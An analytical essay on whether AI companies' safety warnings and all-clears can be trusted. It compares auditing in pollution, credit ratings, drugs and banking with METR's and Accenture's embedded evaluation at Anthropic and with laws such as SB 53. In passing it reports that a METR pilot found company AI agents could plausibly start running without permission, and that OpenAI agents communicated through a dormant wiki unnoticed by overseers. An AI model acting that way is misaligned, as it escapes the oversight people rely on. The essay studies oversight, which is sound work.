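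This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but weaker evidence that the fear is correct. Researchers who worry about extinction may be more likely to answer a survey about it, and academics may also enjoy hearing that their field could decide humanity's future. David Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders are sincere but doesn't consider that a reason to believe them. He says that practically the whole AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalists, a social and intellectual movement. If so, a hundred worried members may have formed their opinion together, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions. His objection applies better to former employees of AI companies who now campaign for safety than to a survey of conference speakers.

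Alexander also replies that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In a 2017 interview, when he was an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said he feared an arms race and hoped that AI organisations could cooperate. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

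These dates count heavily against the idea that executives made up the danger to sell a product. They also weaken Doctorow's theory, because Amodei wanted something like today's proposed agreement before he had a company for it to protect. But an old belief can become profitable, so Amodei may be both the Baptist and the bootlegger. He could have been sincere in 2013 and still have chosen the timing, emphasis and remedy in 2026 with Anthropic's interests in mind.

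Even a developer's honest warning can help to justify speeding up. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises another of Alexander's arguments, that responsible companies might need to build dangerous AI before others do and use their lead to make it safer. Buterin objects that this amounts to the same plan as openly trying to dominate the field.

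Alexander's remaining reply is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb" as business. A company that warns of danger does invite regulators to inspect it, and may put off customers. When an OpenAI adviser proposed a coalition of laboratories in 2017, the company's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly kept asking how it would help OpenAI raise money and win, so he evidently did not see it as a profitable cartel. But OpenAI was then a small organisation with no lead to protect, and a coalition that would have held it back then might benefit it in 2026.

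Later events don't fully support either side. Two days after Burke's story, the companies signed the White House Accord, which left them to police themselves, much as her sources had expected. Anthropic listed its shares in November after months of public warnings, so the warnings did not ruin its prospects with investors. It then delayed its next training run without waiting for rivals to do the same. Doctorow's theory doesn't predict that, because a company seeking shelter from competition gains nothing by slowing down alone. The delay also partly answers Judd Legum's complaint in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (September 2026) that Amodei's proposals were "relatively toothless" and that Anthropic showed no sign of restraining its own development.

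The distraction charge is right about some harms and wrong about others. Burke says talk of unproven threats pushes aside subjects including uncontrolled hacking, yet Amodei based his case for slowing down largely on the Hugging Face incident and said much less about data centres or war. The advertising charge is partly right whatever the motive, because anyone who warns that a model can break into important software also tells customers and competitors that it is very capable. When Anthropic gave such a warning about its model Mythos in April 2026, Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing", though five months later he was giving warnings himself.

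### Why rivals may ignore a true warning

Suspicion about motives can make a true warning useless. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, describes two laboratories that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A warning could be a manoeuvre to make the rival slow down, so the rival may not believe it.

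In a hypothetical case, a laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that the next generation of models is dangerous, and will pause if that rises above 50%. It expects its rival to give a warning 90% of the time if the danger is real and 40% if it is not. After a warning, the laboratory should put the chance of danger at 20% (0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36)), so it carries on, even if the rival is being honest. If it expected a false warning 5% of the time instead, the same warning would raise the chance to 67% and it would pause.

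The paper describes a "hysteresis trap", named after the lag in which a system stays in its old state after conditions have changed. Laboratories that fear losing their place in the race demand so much evidence before they act that even a compelling warning does not lead them to act together. The paper also reports that a laboratory that discloses only its most alarming evidence can undermine trust in all the evidence it shares. For a warning to be as credible as possible, the laboratory that receives it must be almost able to verify the evidence itself.

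Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a race model in which trust has a similar role. If companies trust one another too little, the race always ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may all stop at once or all race on. More transparency can at first make this worse, because a company that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait before stopping itself.

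A laboratory can have reason to withhold even a verified warning. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Haotian Ding (2026) models a warning that the rival fully believes. Because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, the rival also learns that it may be falling behind, and it speeds up if it is sufficiently confident that the other laboratory is ahead. In the model, a laboratory with a valuable lead has the most to lose from this, so it keeps quiet more often.

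Paying laboratories to report danger can therefore make the rival speed up more often. Suppose that 60% of laboratories that find a danger are advanced, and that the rival speeds up if it thinks a laboratory is more than 50% likely to be advanced. In one example calculated from Ding's formulas, 6% of dangerous findings lead to a public warning, and the rival speeds up after a quarter of these warnings. If the reward for reporting doubles, 12% of findings lead to a warning, and the rival speeds up after half of the warnings. The rival then speeds up four times as often, although there are only twice as many warnings.

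Ding's model also explains why the motive for a warning can matter even when the warning is true. If a laboratory's only gain is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn others only when that protection is worth more to it than the harm from a faster rival. On average, such warnings make everyone safer. If the laboratory also gains publicity or a subsidy, it may warn others even when the faster race does more harm than the protection does good. This assumes that the warning leads someone to take a specific precaution, such as repairing vulnerable software, and a general warning of extinction gives defenders much less to repair.

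### How much an interested statement is worth

A statement from someone with a stake in the matter is still evidence. Its strength depends on how much more often that person would make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a company would declare its model safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 60% if it were not. The declaration then multiplies the odds of safety by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. If safe and unsafe seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of safety rises from 50% to 61%.

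| All-clears when safe | All-clears when unsafe | Odds of safety multiplied by | A 50% chance of safety becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% |
| 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 90% |
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 99% |

If a company always gives an all-clear, its statement is not evidence of safety or danger. People who treat every reassurance from industry as a sign of a cover-up are mistaken, unless they have reason to think that the company reassures them more often when its model is unsafe.

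An all-clear from several companies may be little more informative than an all-clear from one. Three independent all-clears of this strength would raise the odds that the danger has passed about fourfold, but if all three companies used the same flawed test, the second and third would hardly change the odds.

The same company's refusal to give an all-clear would be much more informative. It refuses 5% of the time when the model is safe and 40% when it is not, so a refusal divides the odds of safety by 8, and a 50% chance falls to 11%. A statement against interest, meaning one that harms its author's interests if people believe it, can be stronger evidence because the author would seldom make it if it were false.

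This advantage mostly disappears if the company benefits from issuing warnings. Suppose that the publicity leads it to withhold an all-clear from 30% of its safe models as well as 40% of its unsafe ones. If a model was thought to have a 50% chance of being safe, the company's refusal would lower that chance only to 43%. Critics and defenders of Anthropic are in effect arguing about how often it would withhold an all-clear from safe and unsafe models, and nobody has enough past cases to measure this.

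American federal courts face a similar problem. They normally exclude hearsay, but they can admit a statement by an unavailable witness if it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police caught a man with cocaine in his car, and he confessed but said that the drugs belonged to someone else. The Supreme Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker, because someone who admits their own guilt may still lie about other people's.

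Warnings about AI often mix admissions that embarrass the speaker with claims that could serve the speaker's interests. OpenAI admitted that its staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The admission embarrassed the company, and it is hard to see why OpenAI would invent it. OpenAI also argued that every laboratory should meet common standards, which could help it keep up with its competitors. The admission makes OpenAI look candid, but that is no reason to accept its argument for common standards without further evidence.

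It can also be hard to tell how much someone gave up to make a statement. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, which put about $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares, but he could not have counted on that. Jacob Coxon's sacrifice is less clear. Alexander thinks that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars by leaving Anthropic, while Bode stresses that he had worked there for only four months. His resignation also made him well known. Both men seem to have believed what they said, but a personal sacrifice can show only that someone is sincere, since people also give up money for mistaken beliefs.

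The American intelligence agencies are harder still to classify. Klippenstein points out that their 2026 threat assessment calls for humans to keep control of machines but does not mention extinction or superintelligence. Because their budgets depend on threats, describing one so mildly might seem to go against their interest. But they also work for President Trump, who calls the larger danger a hoax, which gives them a reason to leave it out. Pressure from him cannot be the whole explanation, because the Department of Homeland Security was similarly restrained in 2024, under President Biden, although AI systems were much weaker then. Leaving extinction out of a report is also not the same as saying that it won't happen.

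## Who can judge an all-clear without gaining from the answer?

A company's own all-clear is usually weak evidence, so customers and governments will want an outside assessor's judgment. But the company often hires the assessor, who may then also gain from a favourable answer. Economists measured the effect of this conflict of interest in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

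Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year. Each factory used to choose its own auditor and pay the fee, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing clients. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator for two years on 473 factories. At about half of them, they changed the rules:

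- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. If every reported violation was real, 52 of every 93 factories with a clean report were over the limit. A clean report therefore raised the chance that a factory complied only from 41% to 44%.

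Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. If that reduction applied evenly to particulates, about 80% of the factories with clean reports would have been compliant. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and were more truthful under the new ones, so the reform did not succeed just by finding more honest auditors. The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts.

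The reform made several changes at once, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. An AI company that paid into a common fund but still chose its own auditor could not count on the same result. The repeated measurements would be especially hard to copy. A second evaluator can repeat a developer's tests on an existing model, just as an engineer can measure a chimney's smoke again, but nobody can measure how a model that does not exist yet will behave.

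### Who pays for a credit rating

A credit rating is closer to an AI all-clear because it is a forecast of whether a borrower will repay. Rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began to charge the companies that issue bonds, partly because photocopiers made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

The two largest rating agencies began charging bond issuers at different times, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same 797 bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose to match.

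Before the 2008 financial crisis, the credit rating agencies gave their top rating to thousands of securities built from mortgages. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that rating in 2006. The fees don't explain all of this. The agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once, and an agency paid by investors might have used the same models.

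Credit rating agencies long argued that they would not risk their reputations for one client's fee. That argument is stronger for ordinary bonds, which thousands of companies issue, than for mortgage securities, where a few banks supplied much of the business. It is weaker for AI auditors too, because they have only a handful of frontier developers to work for.

In 2010 the US Senate voted for a reform somewhat like Gujarat's, in which an independent board would have assigned an agency to rate each new security of this kind. The final law ordered a study instead, and issuers still choose which agency rates their securities.

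### Public assessors under pressure

A government agency may have another job that conflicts with judging safety, even though it does not need to win clients. In 1954 Congress made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating it. A 1957 study for the commission estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. When the commission's scientists updated the study for larger reactors in the mid-1960s, their worst case rose to about 45,000 deaths. The commission did not publish the update until 1973.

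Officials had an argument for keeping the update private. They thought such an accident was extremely unlikely and feared that a death toll without a probability would mislead the public. But they also wanted companies to build reactors, and it is hard to imagine them withholding an update that lowered the figure.

Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission's work in 1974 and made a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, responsible for safety. This didn't immediately change how the staff thought. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that the new regulator had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

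The American government's main tester of AI models also has a double role. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of their models with the government, and giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation will lead the tests. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business. The department gave the centre its current name in 2025 and also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The centre's testers may be excellent, but their department would welcome a finding that American models are safe.

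Deadlines can pressure an assessor with no such second job. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return promises to decide most applications by a set date. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched just before these dates. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times.

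That figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) because few drugs were withdrawn. FDA officials replied that the data contained errors and that the difference was not statistically significant once they had fixed them. Carpenter and his colleagues published a correction but maintained that drugs approved close to a deadline had more safety problems. Another, innocent explanation is that reviewers take longest over the drugs that worry them.

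The FDA's fees are less of a problem than a rating agency's, because a drug company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug and cannot take its application to a more lenient regulator. The FDA's deadlines are more relevant to AI. Under the executive order of June 2026, the government may have up to 30 days with a new model. Like FDA reviewers, its testers would work with a launch waiting on them, but they would have much less experience of what to look for.

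### When disclosure makes advice worse

A cheaper remedy is to let the company choose and pay its assessor but require both to disclose the arrangement. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) tested a version of this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They asked students to estimate the value of the coins in several jars, which the students saw briefly from a distance. Advisers, who could examine each jar closely, suggested a figure. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more if the estimator was accurate, but others earned more if the estimator guessed high.

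Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when the estimators did not know about the conflict of interest, and about $24 when they did. Estimators who knew about the conflict allowed for it, but not by enough, and they made larger errors and earned less than those who did not know about it.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore gave two reasons why disclosure might make advisers exaggerate. An adviser may raise the figure because they expect the listener to discount it, or may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The students played a short game with strangers and had no reputations to protect, so the effect may be smaller among professionals. Disclosure can also help if advisers are free to avoid the conflict. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who would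 have to disclose a conflict often chose not to have one.

A note that the developer paid for an AI audit is useful mainly if it leads someone to change who pays, because readers won't know how much to discount the result.

### Amodei's proposal

In September 2026, Amodei conceded that although Anthropic's own safety reports already ran to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Ball, a technical writer, adds that a company's account of its own incidents can be incomplete without anyone lying, because someone who works for the company decides where the account ends.

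Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as the first of three steps toward "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Governments would need to help, because competitors cannot legally make some agreements. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators come first because no company can trust another's promise to slow down unless somebody can check it.

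Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This argument isn't wrong just because it also benefits his company, which built its position during the years when he thinks there was no reason to slow down.

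The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and in November Amodei asked for a law requiring other companies to do the same.

### What METR could see and say

METR is Anthropic's main embedded evaluator so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in categories fixed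 beforehand, such as customer data and model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

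This access exposed an omission of the kind Amodei had described. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the report's private version, which METR could read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

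The public statement accurately summarized Anthropic's best estimate, but a reader would have thought the company was comfortably below 2, when it was unsure which side of 2 it was on. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Nobody outside the company could have discovered this from the public report alone.

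METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, which is broader than the categories it announced in October. It explained that the information could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable safety concern, but a company would also want to keep such information from competitors. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they still have to take METR's word for the conclusion.

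### How independent is METR?

Anthropic did not pay METR for the assessment, apart from giving it free use of Anthropic's models. Donors fund METR, and they committed about $71 million in six months of 2026. Donors who worry about AI might prefer alarming findings, so any financial interest METR has probably runs against an all-clear.

Its dependence on access runs the other way. In spring 2026 METR published a pilot study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission or human knowledge. It found that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve this publication, which was an improvement on earlier agreements. But in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the organisation was frank about what it had conceded:

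- Any company could have left the study silently before approving the release of its private information.
- METR objected to redactions only when it had strong reason to.
- It sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR said that its work relies on good relationships with the companies. One reader of the report concluded that METR needs these relationships more than the companies need its evaluation.

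Even a fair assessor can produce misleading results if companies can leave a study without the public being told. If ten companies joined and the three with the worst results dropped out, the public would see seven companies with decent results and not know that any had left. There is no sign that this happened in the pilot, but readers could not tell if it had.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) answers no. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from an audit of someone they had dated or lived with. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

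METR's conduct partly answers the charge about friendships. In its first review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was "very low". Anthropic then planned changes, and METR published both its original review and an updated one. An assessor who only wanted to please the company would not have done that. But Anthropic has so far had little to lose from METR's criticism, because METR did not ask it to cancel a model.

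Gyges makes a stronger case about size and authority. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks assessing a company with thousands of employees. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could complain publicly but could not force Anthropic to continue it.

### The case of Accenture

Accenture, Anthropic's other large evaluator, has different interests. On 18 September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

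Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that the same announcement said the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, though neither arrangement exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Because it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, it would benefit from public confidence in the technology even without a contract with Anthropic.

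In October Anthropic wrote that evaluators should neither hold shares in the company they evaluate nor depend on it. Accenture as a whole could meet that test. If Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual sales of roughly $70 billion. But Faculty, the specialist AI business within Accenture that leads the work, would depend on Anthropic much more, and its staff will write the assessments.

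Anthropic disclosed more about this conflict than it had to. If Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's result applies here, this disclosure alone will not make Accenture's advice more accurate.

### What banks learned from supervisors on the premises

Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators is banking, where government supervisors work inside the largest American banks. These supervisors have far more authority than METR or Accenture. The law gives them access, the bank cannot ask them to leave, and their agencies can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice.

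Bank supervisors have sometimes become too close to the banks they oversee. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, what it should learn from the financial crisis. Its employees told him that supervisors deferred to the banks and cared too much about consensus. One recalled seeing "capture", in which regulators come to serve the industry they regulate, within three weeks of starting the job. Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the New York Fed, later released secret recordings of colleagues discussing how far to challenge the bank. She said she lost her job for refusing to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds.

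Supervisors can also miss a problem because they work in a different part of the company. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office. *Bank Regulators Under Scrutiny in JPMorgan Loss* (2012), a New York Times article, reported that about 110 government examiners worked inside the bank but none sat in that office. Six evaluators at an AI company could easily miss a project that nobody thought to mention.

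*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, provides a better measurement than those individual cases. Many American banks with state charters alternate between federal and state supervisors on a fixed schedule, so the same bank faces both within a few years. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's safety rating about twice as often as state supervisors did. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that state officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. State officials seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and to some extent had fewer resources.

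The assessor's distance from the people a bad result would hurt therefore seems to matter, even when nobody is corrupt. An AI evaluator who eats lunch with the model's developers every day lacks that distance. Rotating the evaluators would help, but new ones would take months to learn how the company works.

Supervision still appears to be worth having even when supervisors are not fully independent. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) compared similar banks that received different amounts of attention from supervisors because some ranked among the largest in their district. The banks that received more attention made less risky loans and did not grow more slowly.

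### Audits under the White House Accord

The White House Accord extends outside assessment to six companies, but on weaker terms than METR's. Each company is to hire its own auditor, Stan reports, and the findings will go to a committee of the company's board. A similar promise in 2023 was vaguer still. Fortune (2023) noted that seven companies had accepted some third-party oversight, with no detail about who would audit them.

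| Assessor | Who selects it? | Who pays? | Who grants access? | Who publishes? | Can it stop the activity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor after the reform | Chance | Central fund | The state | Nobody; the report goes to the regulator | No, but the regulator can |
| American bank supervisor | Government | Fees set by law, or the central bank's income | The law | Mostly nobody; findings are confidential | Yes, through the agency |
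| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors | Anthropic | METR, with redactions | No |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not settled | No |
| Auditor under the accord | Each company | Each company | Each company | No public report promised | No |

METR's right to publish is its main advantage over the others, including bank supervisors. In the remaining columns, the AI assessors resemble Gujarat's auditors before the reform. This doesn't mean half of their clean reports will be false, because the Gujarat auditors did cheap, routine work that few people read, and a false report on a famous AI company would attract much more attention. But the accord relies on its auditors' professional pride, whereas Gujarat's reform relied on changing auditors' incentives.

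Research on auditing AI developers has focused on making the results easier to interpret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level examines particular systems for a limited time. An audit at the highest level is continuous and designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Without such a scale, a company could truthfully announce after either kind of audit that auditors had checked its model, and the public would probably assume the audit was more thorough than the lowest level.

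*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) considers the narrower task of checking whether a company follows its own safety framework. Such a review would be easier than judging whether a model is safe, because the reviewer could compare documents and decisions with a written rule. But it would have caught fewer of the problems of 2025 and 2026, since a company that had removed its promise to pause could easily pass.

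Another approach is to rely less on assessors the company invites. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, calls for legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws in AI systems, and a standard way to report what they find. Outsiders have already found things that companies had not disclosed. Brittney Ball recalls that OpenAI's agents had been using a dormant German wiki to communicate, and that the public learned of it only because independent researchers noticed. But uninvited researchers can examine only what reaches the outside world, and companies run the most dangerous tests internally.

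The six companies could adopt a scheme closer to Gujarat's by paying into one fund. An outside body could assign evaluators to them, and a second team could repeat some of the first team's tests. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said of METR's access that expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If each company paid $20 million a year, the fund would have $120 million a year, a small sum for companies of this size.

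The main obstacles are therefore finding independent experts and protecting company secrets, rather than money. Few people are qualified to do the work, and many of them have worked at a frontier developer, hope to, or have friends at one. Assigning evaluators at random achieves little if there are only two or three to choose from. The companies would also have to show their secrets to people they had not picked, some of whom would evaluate a competitor the following year.

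An assessor would probably also need the power to delay a release, because otherwise a company could ignore an unfavourable report. That power would give the assessor its own interest in the answer. The public would blame it for any disaster it had allowed but would rarely notice the benefits of a model it had held back, so the assessor would be tempted to refuse too often. For the most severe dangers, a mistaken refusal is easier to correct than a mistaken approval, because the assessor can still approve the model later.

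## What would make a false all-clear costly to the one who gives it?

An outside assessor may find that an all-clear was unjustified, but the finding will not deter a company that loses nothing by it. A penalty adds to the company's possible losses. In the payoff model, let *F* be the penalty for an unjustified all-clear and *q* the chance that the developer has to pay it. Leaving aside ordinary accidents, the developer now gains only if

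*B* > *p* × *L* + *q* × *F*

Suppose again that a developer worth $1 trillion stands to gain $20 billion and sees a 1% chance that the danger persists. It already expects to lose $10 billion, so the penalty deters it only if *q* × *F* is more than the remaining $10 billion of the gain.

If a court can act only after the danger has become evident, *q* is at most 1%. The fine would then have to exceed $1 trillion, and the developer would have nothing left to pay it with. If a court can instead punish a developer for giving an all-clear without adequate evidence, it doesn't have to wait for a catastrophe. If investigators catch half of such statements, a fine of a little over $20 billion would be enough. A rule against unsupported claims can therefore be a much stronger deterrent than a rule against claims that turn out to be false.

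### Laws against misleading safety statements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law.

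The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

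Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The ban covers smaller frontier developers too, but the penalty applies only to large ones. Even if the developer in the example were certain to be fined $1 million, its gain would shrink by only 0.005%. The publicity and the internal documents that come out in court would probably hurt it more than the fine.

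SB 53 also makes an exception for any statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who calls a model safe while knowing it is dangerous fails the first condition, and one who believes it is safe but never checked fails the second. But an executive who sincerely relies on a flawed test that the whole industry uses will probably meet both, although the mistake could do as much harm as a lie. Motivated reasoning tends to produce this kind of error, because people who examine bad results more closely than good ones can usually defend each step they took.

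The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists the exception among the final changes, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. There is a good argument for the exception, since the science is young and a developer that could be fined for any honest mistake would have reason to publish less.

New York's RAISE Act will impose a nearly identical ban, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state has cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original figures, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach.

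| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Any statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Information that developers of general-purpose models give the European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher |
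| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 for these fines |

The European Commission can fine a developer that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whether intentionally or through negligence. A developer with $40 billion in sales could pay up to $1.2 billion, 1,200 times the Californian maximum. But this rule does not cover what the company tells the public. A careless all-clear in a press release would be punishable only if it broke another law, such as the EU's rules on misleading consumers.

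### Consumer law

American consumer law, though not written with AI catastrophes in mind, is stricter than SB 53 in one respect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them, even if the company believed the claim. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it, so it can ask for the evidence without first having to show that the claim is false.

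In October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents and safeguards, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The agency also demanded marketing materials, which would let investigators compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, which reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the inquiry began in the summer. The FTC has not announced any finding against either company.

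The FTC's main weakness is that it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It first obtains an order, then can seek fines if the company breaks it. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the agency's usual way of making companies repay consumers. A statement that humanity is safe from AI may also be too far removed from anyone's purchase to count as consumer deception.

States can often seek larger sums. Curi reports that on the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. In November, California sued the company over its cybersecurity incidents. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.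 No court has yet ruled on these claims.

California's general consumer laws allow a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, far less than the $1 million in SB 53, the state's AI law, but courts can count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of some 242,000 violations. A developer that showed every customer an unjustified all-clear might therefore face a larger penalty under the consumer laws than under SB 53.

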